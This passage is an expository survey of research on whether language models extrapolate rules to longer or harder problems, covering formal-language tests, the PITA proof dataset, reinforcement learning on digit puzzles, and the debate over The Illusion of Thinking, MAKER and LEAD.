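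The researchers compared transformers with the older LSTM, its extension the xLSTM, and the more recent Mamba. These three networks read a string one symbol at a time and update a running memory. A fifth model, which was purely linear, failed to learn the languages. The table gives the percentage of completed strings that followed the unbroken rule, averaged over five runs.

| Rule to keep | Rule the prompt breaks | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
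|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50.0 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | a's before b's | 15.4 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Round brackets paired and nested | 12.7 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
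| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 12.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

The LSTM did best, or tied for best, on the two languages that require telling odd from even. The transformer did best on the next three, and the LSTM was slightly ahead on the last. Even on familiar prompts, the transformer produced an even number of a's only 39% of the time on the first language and 16% on the second. It had not learned that rule, so its low scores on these two languages are not really failures to extrapolate. Its results on the first language also varied greatly from run to run.

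Mészáros and colleagues scored the model generously, reporting the highest rule accuracies rather than those at a fixed point in training and counting only strings that the model had properly ended. Still, an accuracy of 98% against a chance level of 12.7% is strong evidence that the transformer had learned something about square brackets that did not depend on the round ones being correct.

It is less obvious that a model ought to keep the second rule. The training data never shows what to do after a mistake, and a model could reasonably treat the broken prompt as part of another language. Mészáros and colleagues argue that an ideal learner would weigh every explanation of the training data by its simplicity and continue the prompt accordingly. This learner cannot be computed, but their transformer showed signs of favoring simplicity. When it learned the language of equal a's and b's, it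 learned the order before the matching numbers.

### Testing a model whose training data is secret

A tester who trains the network can filter the data and know exactly what is missing. Outsiders can't check this for a commercial model, and a region that is rare in the training data is a much weaker test than one that is absent. Chen and colleagues discuss earlier work in which adding a tiny share of long examples to the training data greatly improved performance on long problems. They explain that a model trained only on three-digit sums may learn to ignore further digits, while a few five-digit sums force it to take them into account.

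Failures are easier to interpret than successes. As with SimpleLogic's two samplers, a large accuracy gap between regions of similar size shows that the model isn't applying the rule throughout, whatever its training data contained. If the model succeeds in both regions, it may have extrapolated, or it may have trained on both, so the tester can report accuracy over a stated range but not extrapolation.

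The prompt should also state the rule in full. A network that learned x₂ from examples with x₁ = 1 made no logical mistake, because x₂ and x₁x₂ fit its data equally well. If the prompt defines the target as x₁x₂, the answer x₂ is wrong when x₁ = −1.

The tester should hold out a region where the rule and the simplest alternative rules give different outputs, and should include some irrelevant variables. New inputs alone are not enough, because some benchmarks meant to test unfamiliar problems may stay close to the training data, as Barman and colleagues warn.

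To make a claim about extrapolation, the tester needs a model with known training data and should train it more than once. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 transformers that had all learned to turn statements into questions perfectly. The training sentences fitted both of two rules: moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or moving the main clause's auxiliary there. On sentences such as "The dog that can bark will run", where the rules give different questions, the models split into two groups, one for each rule. A tester who had trained only one model would have seen only one of these outcomes.

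## Training on short problems and testing on long ones

Length is convenient to hold out because a generator can make problems longer without changing the rules. The tester trains a model on problems up to a set length and then tests it on longer ones. Researchers call success on the longer problems length generalization. RuleTaker included a small version of this test, going only two steps past the training depth. Larger experiments from 2026 show that the result depends heavily on the kind of problem, and that the split between short and long problems can easily distort it.

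### PITA

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built PITA, a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if … then". Each statement comes with a worked search for a proof in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs step by step. A statement counts as true if it holds for all values of its variables. For example, p → (p ∨ q), or "if p, then p or q", is true, but p → q, or "if p, then q", is false because p might be true and q false.

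A search program writes these records. It tries the possible proof steps in a fixed order and backs up at each dead end. The record ends when the program finds a proof, if the statement is true, or when it has no steps left to try, if the statement is false.

Tong and colleagues describe a family of problems by its depth and breadth. They measure depth as the number of distinct proof states (what remains to be proved at a given moment) that the search visits. Dead ends count, so this number can exceed the depth of the shortest proof. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Renaming variables does not make a new statement, so p → q and q → p count as one statement, while p → p counts separately.

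PITA has four parts:

- The full set has 3.6 million statements, covering every combination of "and", "or" and "if … then" up to a small size. It is the broadest.
- The if-then set has 11 million statements that use only →. It is also fairly broad.
- The membership set has 8.7 million statements that ask whether a variable appears in a list. For example, p → (q ∨ p ∨ r) is true because p is in the list. This set is the narrowest, since all its statements have the same form.
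- The pigeonhole set has 51,000 statements about whether two pigeons must share a hole, with limits on which holes each pigeon may use. Proofs of such statements can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes. This set is narrow and by far the deepest.

The title compares the broad, shallow sets to a round loaf and the narrow, deep ones to a long one.

The researchers fine-tuned some models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to answer true or false immediately, and others to write out the whole search first. They trained both kinds on the half of each set with the shorter proofs and tested them on the half with the longer proofs. Both kinds were highly accurate on new statements within the training range.

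The table gives average percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder on the longer half. The pigeonhole results come from the 7-billion-parameter version, and the rest come from the 32-billion-parameter version. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on true statements and accuracy on false ones.

| Set | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with proofs | Unfinished, with proofs | Balanced accuracy, direct | Balanced accuracy, with proofs |
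|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 | 79.7 | 87.9 to 88.9 |
| If-then | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 | 59.1 | 66.6 to 69.6 |
| Membership | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 96.2 to 97.1 |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 | 90.5 | 33.8 to 59.4 |

Writing proofs helped on the two broad sets and hurt on the two narrow ones in all three model families. On the pigeonhole set, the average drop was 47 points, and Tong and colleagues reported that the largest gap was 50 points.

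On the if-then set, writing proofs improved accuracy by 42 points over the direct model, but balanced accuracy by only 7 to 11. True statements made up 99% of the training half but only 14.3% of the test half, so a model that had learned to always answer "true" would do very well in training and badly in the test. The direct model came close to this, with 91.0% of the true test statements right but only 27.1% of the false ones.

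On the pigeonhole set, the proof-writing model was right in 36.6% of runs and wrong in 14%. In the other 49.4%, it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without answering, and the researchers scored these runs as failures. About 72% of the answers it did give were right, still below the direct model's 83.4%. Some correct proofs in the longer half of the set may be too long to finish within the limit, since the set contains about a billion tokens, or roughly 20,000 for an average statement with its proof.

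The direct model's success on this set is also hard to interpret. All 51,000 statements come from 36 sets of conditions, with the brackets in every possible arrangement. Moving the brackets within a chain of "or"s doesn't change whether it is true, but it does change the search and so the length of the proof. The same conditions may therefore appear in both the training and test problems, and a direct model could do well by recognizing them. In the membership set, a direct model only has to look for one name in a list, while a model writing out the proof has to open the brackets one pair at a time. The two narrow sets are good evidence that writing out a long search can reduce accuracy, but much weaker evidence that direct answers extrapolate to problems that really need many steps.

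Another experiment tested whether the models had benefited from writing proofs or merely from training on them. The researchers took models already trained on proofs and continued training one copy to answer directly and another to write proofs, using about the same number of training tokens. On the if-then set, median accuracy was 30% for direct answers and 57% with proofs. On the full set, it was 69% and 82%. Both copies had the same early training on proofs, so that training can't account for the difference. On the narrow sets, though, the direct copies again did better.

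Correct answers often came with faulty proofs. The researchers checked 100 outputs per set with Lean. For a model trained on the if-then set, only one of the 37 "true" answers had a valid proof, while all 32 "true" answers on the membership set did. Writing something like a proof evidently helped on the if-then set even when the proof was wrong.

### A simpler version of the reversal

Tong and colleagues then looked for the same reversal in a task simple enough to analyse. The task has B branches (the breadth), each a chain of D symbols (the depth) in which every symbol implies the next. The model sees two symbols and decides whether the first implies the second. The symbols are at most k places apart in training and further apart in the test. In every false pair, the two symbols come from different branches, so the model only has to tell whether both are on the same branch.

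The networks were single-layer transformers with no position markers. The direct version answered from the pair alone, while the other version first listed the rest of the second symbol's branch.

Listing the branch makes distance irrelevant. Whether the second symbol is 3 places after the first or 20, the network ends up with the first symbol and the whole branch, and without position markers it can't use their order. If it gets all the training pairs right, it will therefore get the more distant ones right too. The direct version doesn't list the branch, and its accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly as 1/B², mostly because it rejected pairs that were on the same branch.

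Long branches cause a different problem. The trained network gave nearly equal weight to every symbol, so in effect it worked from their average. In a true pair, one symbol counts twice in that average, and the longer the list, the less this matters. Suppose each symbol is a list of H random numbers with variance 1, and the network averages L symbols. Each number in the average then has variance 1/L for a false pair and (L + 2)/L² for a true one, a difference of only 2/L². Since L grows with D, the network's accuracy can exceed 50% by at most an amount proportional to

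√H / D

With the list, the network's width H has to grow with the square of the depth D for the network to stay accurate on longer branches, so doubling the depth requires four times the width. In the direct version, which doesn't use the list, H only has to grow in proportion to D.

The theory covers only part of what happened in PITA. It assumes that the list is complete and correct, so it does not apply to runs that never finish. The list is also the same length in training and testing, while PITA's test proofs are longer than any in training. When the researchers let the list end as soon as it reached the first symbol, generalization became much worse. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong and Çakar's Kempner Institute summary for general readers, attributes the harm from long traces to dilution. The paper is more cautious and treats the simple task as a companion to PITA, not an explanation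 of it.

The paper also lists several limits. The models imitated fixed formal proofs under supervised training, so the results may not carry over to reasoning in ordinary language or to models that develop their own reasoning traces through reinforcement learning. The four sets differ in vocabulary, sentence form and token length as well as in depth and breadth, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

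### What changes with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, whatever method it uses. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, tested whether a model keeps a good method when the problems get harder. A program can check every answer to their problems, though they are not logic puzzles. The model sees the Python code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and has to find several inputs that produce that output. In one function, each output digit is the average of two neighbouring input digits, rounded down. An output of 3 means that the two input digits add up to 6 or 7, which rules out most pairs but leaves several possible.

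A model can work backwards from such equations, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration. They used another language model to classify the reasoning traces, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 examples.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 18 functions, with outputs of 4 to 6 digits and two solutions to find. On six new functions of the same kind and size, the trained model got about 91% right and used derivation 85% of the time. So it had already learned a method that worked on unfamiliar functions.

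The harder tests asked for three to six solutions, used outputs of 6 to 10 digits, did both, or used functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. Asking for more solutions had little effect, and accuracy stayed above 80%. On the other three tests, the model derived its answers in fewer than 50% of traces. Accuracy dropped to 6% on the functions that change the length, though these differ from the training functions in more than size. In most failures, the model kept guessing strings until it ran out of tokens. In many cases it had stopped using a sound method, but a tester who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the problems had become too long for that method to work.

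The remedy was to mix in an equal number of problems with exactly one solution, such as those using a function that reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. These problems are less like the harder tests, which ask for several solutions, but they make guessing nearly useless because only one of the 10ⁿ strings of n digits is right. Derivation rose from 48% to 91% on the length-changing functions and accuracy improved greatly, while accuracy on the familiar sizes hardly changed. A shorter output limit during training and extra restrictions on the digits also penalized guessing and made derivation more common.

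The model used derivation most often when trained on three single-solution problems for every ordinary one, but it was less accurate than when trained on equal numbers of each. Pang and Wang attribute this to slips in arithmetic and too little practice at finding several solutions. They considered two other base models unsuitable for the experiment, because a Llama model reached only 27.1% on familiar sizes after training and a newer Qwen model reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. How common this collapse is in other models is still unknown.

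When a model sees worked solutions during training also affects how well it handles longer problems. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million weights from scratch and tested them on puzzles larger than any in their training. Some models saw worked solutions only in a separate stage before reinforcement learning. Others saw them at the end of pretraining and during reinforcement learning, mixed in with the other training data. The best model of the second kind did better on the larger puzzles than the best model with a separate stage, although it had been behind on ordinary-sized puzzles before reinforcement learning. A length test run partway through training may therefore rank training methods in the wrong order.

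### Puzzles of growing size

In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 and tested them at sizes 8 to 10. Size means something different in each puzzle: the number of blocks to restack in Block World, disks in the Tower of Hanoi, checkers of each colour in Checkers Jumping, and pairs of people in River Crossing, where a boat must carry everyone over without leaving certain people together.

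The models were T5-small, with 60 million weights, and GPT-2, with 124 million. Each received the current position and the goal, predicted the next position, and continued from its own prediction. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was legal and the model took at most twice the minimum number of moves. The table gives the best model's accuracy on each puzzle, along with average solution lengths calculated from the published totals.

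| Puzzle | Average moves, sizes 1–7 | Average moves, sizes 8–10 | Solved, sizes 1–7 (%) | Solved, sizes 8–10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block World | 5.9 | 8.7 | 97.27 | 81.00 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 35.3 | 596.3 | 11.11 | 0.00 |
| Checkers Jumping | 28.4 | 55.3 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| River Crossing | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the Block World results provide evidence about extrapolation, because the models had already failed at familiar sizes on the other three puzzle types. The few Checkers Jumping puzzles they solved had the same start and goal. In Block World, T5's accuracy was 84% at sizes 8 and 9 and 75% at size 10. The decline was gentle, but solutions were on average only about three moves longer than in training, so this mainly tested T5 on more blocks rather than longer plans. GPT-2 solved at most 25% of the Block World puzzles at familiar sizes and none of the larger ones.

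Mannem and colleagues attribute the differences partly to compounding errors, as in the 35-digit sums. With an independent 1% chance of a mistake on each move, a model would solve about 91% of nine-move puzzles but fewer than 1% of 600-move puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks is therefore a severe test, since it takes 1,023 moves. But compounding errors don't explain why the models failed with two disks, which take only three moves, or on River Crossing, where the solutions are short. The researchers' other explanation, that moves are harder to check in some puzzles than in others, fits River Crossing better. To check a move in Block World, a model only has to look at the top of one stack, while in River Crossing it has to check who is with whom on both banks and in the boat.

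A tester can also hold out solving strategies. *ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) grades Sudoku and three related number puzzles by the strategies they require. A basic Sudoku strategy is to remove a placed digit from the options of every other cell in its row, column and box. In a harder one, the solver first notices that two cells in a row can only hold 2 and 8, then uses the basic strategy to remove both digits from the rest of the row. Like ZebraLogic's generator, the one in *ClassicLogic* deletes clues as long as the solution remains unique, but it also requires that a solver restricted to the permitted strategies can still find that solution. This extra check only stops a puzzle from being too hard. To make sure a puzzle is hard enough, a tester should also confirm that the solver fails with the easier strategies alone.

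Shahid and Rothe trained three systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, none of them language models, on easy and moderate puzzles. On hard puzzles, which require new combinations of the strategies from training, the best system solved only 20% to 24%, depending on the game. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the new combinations, because the hard puzzles also took longer to solve. In a sample of Sudoku puzzles, a solver applied an average of 24.7 strategies to the hard ones and 12.8 to the moderate ones. The systems also made mistakes in reading the clues, which were images of handwritten digits.

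### Designing the cut

A tester should first confirm that the model succeeds on new problems within the training range, since otherwise a low score on longer problems can't be attributed to length. Splitting the data at the median length, as in PITA, leaves plenty on both sides, but many test problems may then be only slightly longer than the training ones. Reporting accuracy at each length, including some far above the median, shows whether it falls gradually or sharply. Xie and colleagues instead trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles of one size and tested on other sizes. With a commercial model, the tester doesn't know the training lengths and can only make the problems harder and see where accuracy falls.

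The choice of length measure also matters, because the same problem can fall on different sides of the split between training and test depending on whether length is counted in blocks, moves or proof tokens. Versions of a problem that differ only in brackets or names belong on the same side.

Splitting the data by proof length can also upset the balance of true and false statements. A search ends as soon as it finds a proof, but it must exhaust every option to establish that there is none, so long records more often belong to false statements. In PITA's membership set, half of all statements were true, but the share was 64.6% in the training half and 38.7% in the test half. The tester can correct this by using equal numbers of true and false statements at each length. *SAT-RL* similarly aims for an even split between solvable and unsolvable yes-or-no problems in its first stage of training.

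PITA probably had enough data to balance true and false statements in the if-then set, at least across the training half as a whole. That half had about 5.5 million statements, so the 1% that were false would come to about 55,000. Adding an equal number of true statements would give a balanced set of 110,000, more than the 80,000 examples each model trained on. Balanced accuracy is a weaker remedy, because it corrects the score but not what the model has learned from unbalanced data.

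For every run, the tester should record the right answer and whether the model's answer was right, wrong or missing. Tong and colleagues had not saved the right answers for unfinished runs, so the balanced accuracy on the pigeonhole set could be anywhere from 33.8% to 59.4%. The output limit should leave room for the longest correct solution. If it does, the tester can rerun some unfinished problems with a higher limit to see whether the model completes them or keeps repeating itself. Mannem and colleagues distinguish between illegal moves, unreadable output, loops and stopping too early, which shows whether a model has lost track of the rules or only of the goal.

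Accuracy on finished runs alone can overstate the ability of a model that fails to finish the hard problems, so a report needs both that accuracy and the share of all problems solved. If the model is allowed to answer "I don't know", those cases can be counted separately. SAT-RL's training reward for the answer itself is 1 if it is right, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 if it is wrong, so guessing on a yes-or-no question loses points on average.

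Each of these comparisons needs more than one trained copy of a model, because results can vary widely between copies. On the if-then set, the proof-writing models averaged 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 25 points across nine trained copies.

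## Raising difficulty until accuracy falls

A tester can easily enlarge problems until a commercial model's accuracy drops, but the resulting curve is hard to interpret because a model can fail on a large problem for reasons that have little to do with understanding the rule. The best-known dispute over such a curve began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on puzzles beyond a certain size.

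### ZebraLogic

Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 logic grids, 40 for each combination of 2 to 6 houses and 2 to 6 attributes. The smallest grid can be filled in 4 ways and the largest in about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Each model got one worked example, and a grid counted as solved only if every cell was right. The table gives the percentage of grids solved, grouped by the number of ways to fill them. The first two models are reasoning models.

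| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 |

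Most models had trouble once a puzzle had more than about ten million possible grids or caused more than 20 conflicts in the Z3 solver. Among the three Llama models, size helped little on hard puzzles. The largest has about fifty times as many weights as the smallest and solved twice as many of the easiest puzzles, but neither solved any of the hardest. The comparison between o1 and R1 is less reliable because the researchers ran o1 three times and kept its best result.

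They also tried giving GPT-4o more attempts. With 128 tries per puzzle, it produced at least one correct grid for 69.1% of the puzzles, but for only 7.0% of the hardest group. Someone still has to pick out the correct grid, and choosing by majority vote raised the overall score only from 31.7% to about 38%. A short program could find it by checking each grid against the clues, but the score would then measure the model and the program together.

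Longer reasoning helped much more. An early version of o1 wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, compared with about 540 for GPT-4o. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1 wrote roughly 400 tokens per conflict, but the total levelled off above 30 conflicts. Asking GPT-4o to check its answer for mistakes raised its score by just over one point, and asking a second time lost most of that gain.

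Lin and colleagues called the decline a "curse of complexity" and concluded that larger models alone would not overcome it. The leading models of 2026 solve nearly all of the puzzles. The point where accuracy falls depends on the model and the test conditions, and it can change a lot in a year.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the four puzzles that Mannem and colleagues later gave to small models. In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the solver has to move the whole stack to another peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the other N − 1 disks out of the way and later move them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a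 minimum of

2ᴺ − 1

moves. Checkers Jumping, where N red and N blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping, takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World asks for a new arrangement of stacked blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out every move in each answer, and a single illegal move made it wrong.

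On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored at or near zero. Sizes were not comparable across puzzles, though. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

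As puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer traces up to a point, then shorter ones near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. This drop in trace length was clearest in o3-mini. When the prompt supplied an algorithm, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and that there might be a basic limit to what they can gain from longer reasoning.

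### The objections

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the design of the experiment had caused the failures. (The acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

One objection was that output limits caused the failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write. Models also sometimes cut a list short, explaining that this was to avoid a long answer, and the simulator would score the incomplete list as a failure. But output limits are unlikely to be the main explanation, because eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

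The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the experiment included puzzles with more pairs and counted every answer to them as wrong, including any that correctly called the puzzle impossible.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could write down the procedure, but not that they could carry it out for 32,767 moves. The program is also a standard exercise that probably appears many times in their training data.

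### Reruns and replies

To separate these explanations, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) reran two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they requested only a few moves at a time and continued from the position Gemini had reached, so no single answer had to be long. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of Gemini took turns, problems began at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

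For River Crossing, the group used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution to that puzzle is long but requires no search. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so every actor stays with the right agent, and repeating this moves everyone across in 197 crossings. Gemini had the most difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings are safe. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as is the number of clauses in random 3-SAT.

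In November 2025, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper and answered the critics. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. They also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. Together with Gemini's failures on short requests, this is a convincing reply to the objection about output limits, because a shortage of output space can't explain a wrong move so near the start.

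They also dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, saying that these need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the problem. They noted that the models had already failed at three pairs. This holds for the models they tested but not for reasoning models in general, because Gemini had little trouble with the two-seat boat used in that puzzle.

Their defence of the algorithm result is weaker. Critics had suggested that models already know the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it adds nothing. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Checkers Jumping and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied is a search that tries every legal move and backs up at dead ends. It doesn't specify the next move, and carrying it out by hand can take far more steps than the solution. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether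 a model can follow a procedure that specifies each move.

The observation that reasoning traces shrink still holds. Gemini's token use per request also fell once the Tower of Hanoi became too hard for it. The cause is unclear: the drop may reflect a basic limit, as the Apple group suggests, or training may have taught the models to keep hopeless or repetitive answers short.

### How small errors add up

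Accuracy can collapse suddenly without any change in how a model works, because small errors compound, as in the 35-digit sums. At accuracy p per move, the chance of T correct moves in a row is pᵀ. The table shows this chance, in percent, for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
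| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0 | 1.7 | 66 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, from 31 moves with five disks to 1,023 with ten. A model with 99% accuracy per move would therefore complete a flawless run about 73% of the time with five disks but almost never with ten, which looks like a collapse on a graph. Even a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would complete a flawless ten-disk run only about 36% of the time.

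This model also explains one of the puzzling Apple results. Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. With a constant 1% error rate per move, half of all long runs go wrong by move 69, whatever the number of disks, so some runs with 12 disks will fail earlier than some with ten.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by setting R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable next token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks, whereas it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with ordinary random sampling. They concluded that sampling wasn't the main cause. But a model whose most probable move is occasionally wrong will accumulate errors even without randomness, so the experiment doesn't rule out accumulated errors as the cause of the collapse.

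Accumulated error doesn't explain the failures on River Crossing, where models often went wrong by the fourth crossing, just as it didn't explain the failures of Mannem and colleagues' small models. Choosing a crossing requires looking ahead, while the standard procedure for the Tower of Hanoi determines each move. Errors are also not strictly independent, since a reasoning model can notice and correct a mistake or be misled by an earlier one.

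### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors are the problem, correcting them at every step should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built MAKER, a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode.

MAKER made separate requests for every move. Each request contained the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. MAKER discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because confused answers often had one of these faults. It then collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and passed the winning position to the next request.

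Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer first gets k votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy per vote, a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. With a lead of two, it would succeed only about 35% of the time, and without voting, essentially never. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move.

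The formula assumes that errors are independent. To check this, the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random positions, and it got none of them wrong both times. A few steps in the full run were still much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The error rate per move barely changed as the number of disks grew.

That last result is the most relevant to rule comprehension. A small model could apply the stated strategy to a 20-disk position about as reliably as to one with far fewer disks, so failure on a long run is poor evidence that a model can't use the rule. However, the researchers supplied the strategy, and a program tracked the position and counted the votes, so the model didn't have to find the procedure or keep following it over a long answer.

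A tester can measure these abilities separately. Asking for one move from each of many randomly chosen positions tests whether the model can apply the strategy. Asking for the complete solution also tests whether it can keep applying the strategy to the end. If the prompt leaves out the strategy, the model must also find it.

### When the same step keeps failing

Voting only works if wrong answers are in the minority. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this condition fails in Checkers Jumping. They supplied the best strategy and requested one move at a time, as in MAKER. Errors in the Tower of Hanoi were rare and evenly spread, but in Checkers Jumping they clustered on a few steps. With 12 or more checkers per side, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on its hardest steps. On those steps, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, and once the system accepts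 a wrong position, nothing later corrects it.

The models usually chose the right move but then copied the board incorrectly, dropping or adding a checker in a long row of the same colour, so their errors had little to do with the rules of the game. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most of o4-mini's errors were in choosing the move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent many of the copying errors, though they didn't test this. Different models also failed on different steps, so the difficulty of the puzzle itself doesn't fully explain where they failed.

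The LEAD method first asks the model for several independent predictions of the next move. If they all agree, it accepts the move. If not, it has the model write out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It rejects any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining sequences. A model that fails on a step in isolation sometimes gets it right when it starts from an earlier position.

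With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of runs with 13 checkers per side, while one-step requests failed beyond 11. GPT-5.2 solved every run with 13 to 16 checkers and 80% with 17. LEAD's success depends most on including sequences that start from other positions. When it used only sequences from the current position, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers fell from 76% to 0%.

The improvement required many more tokens: at 13 checkers, where a solution takes 195 moves, o4-mini used about 7 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting. But neither the model nor the strategy in the prompt had changed, so the earlier failures did not show the limit of what the model could do with the rule.

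### When the model stops using the rule

In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy may fall because a model makes a mistake while following the right procedure. It can also fall because the model has switched to another method, as when Pang and Wang's model began guessing whole strings of digits. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a switch in tasks where the prompt contains every rule the model needs.

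Each prompt gives the model a grammar (a set of rewriting rules) and a string of symbols. The model must decide whether the rules can produce the string. In a tiny example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and B becomes E F. Four more rules turn C, D, E and F into the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. This grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". Larger grammars have many ways to rewrite each letter, so the model has to search for a combination that works.

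The researchers generated 200 grammars with up to about 500 rules of each kind and strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested eight models, all from spring 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o3 did best with 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and every model was near chance on the largest grammars. The strings that the grammar couldn't produce were random sequences, which are easier to reject than near misses, so scores would probably have been lower if the test had used near misses.

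Standard methods for this problem take a number of steps proportional to the size of the grammar times the cube of the string's length. A model that follows such a method should use many more tokens as strings get longer. Instead, the models' token use peaked early, at around a tenth of the allowed maximum, and then fell.

For the three GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the traces into those that worked through the rules and those that relied on a guess. Rule-based answers were common for short strings, but guesses quickly replaced them as the strings got longer. In one trace, a model correctly rejected a string, but its stated reason was that the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

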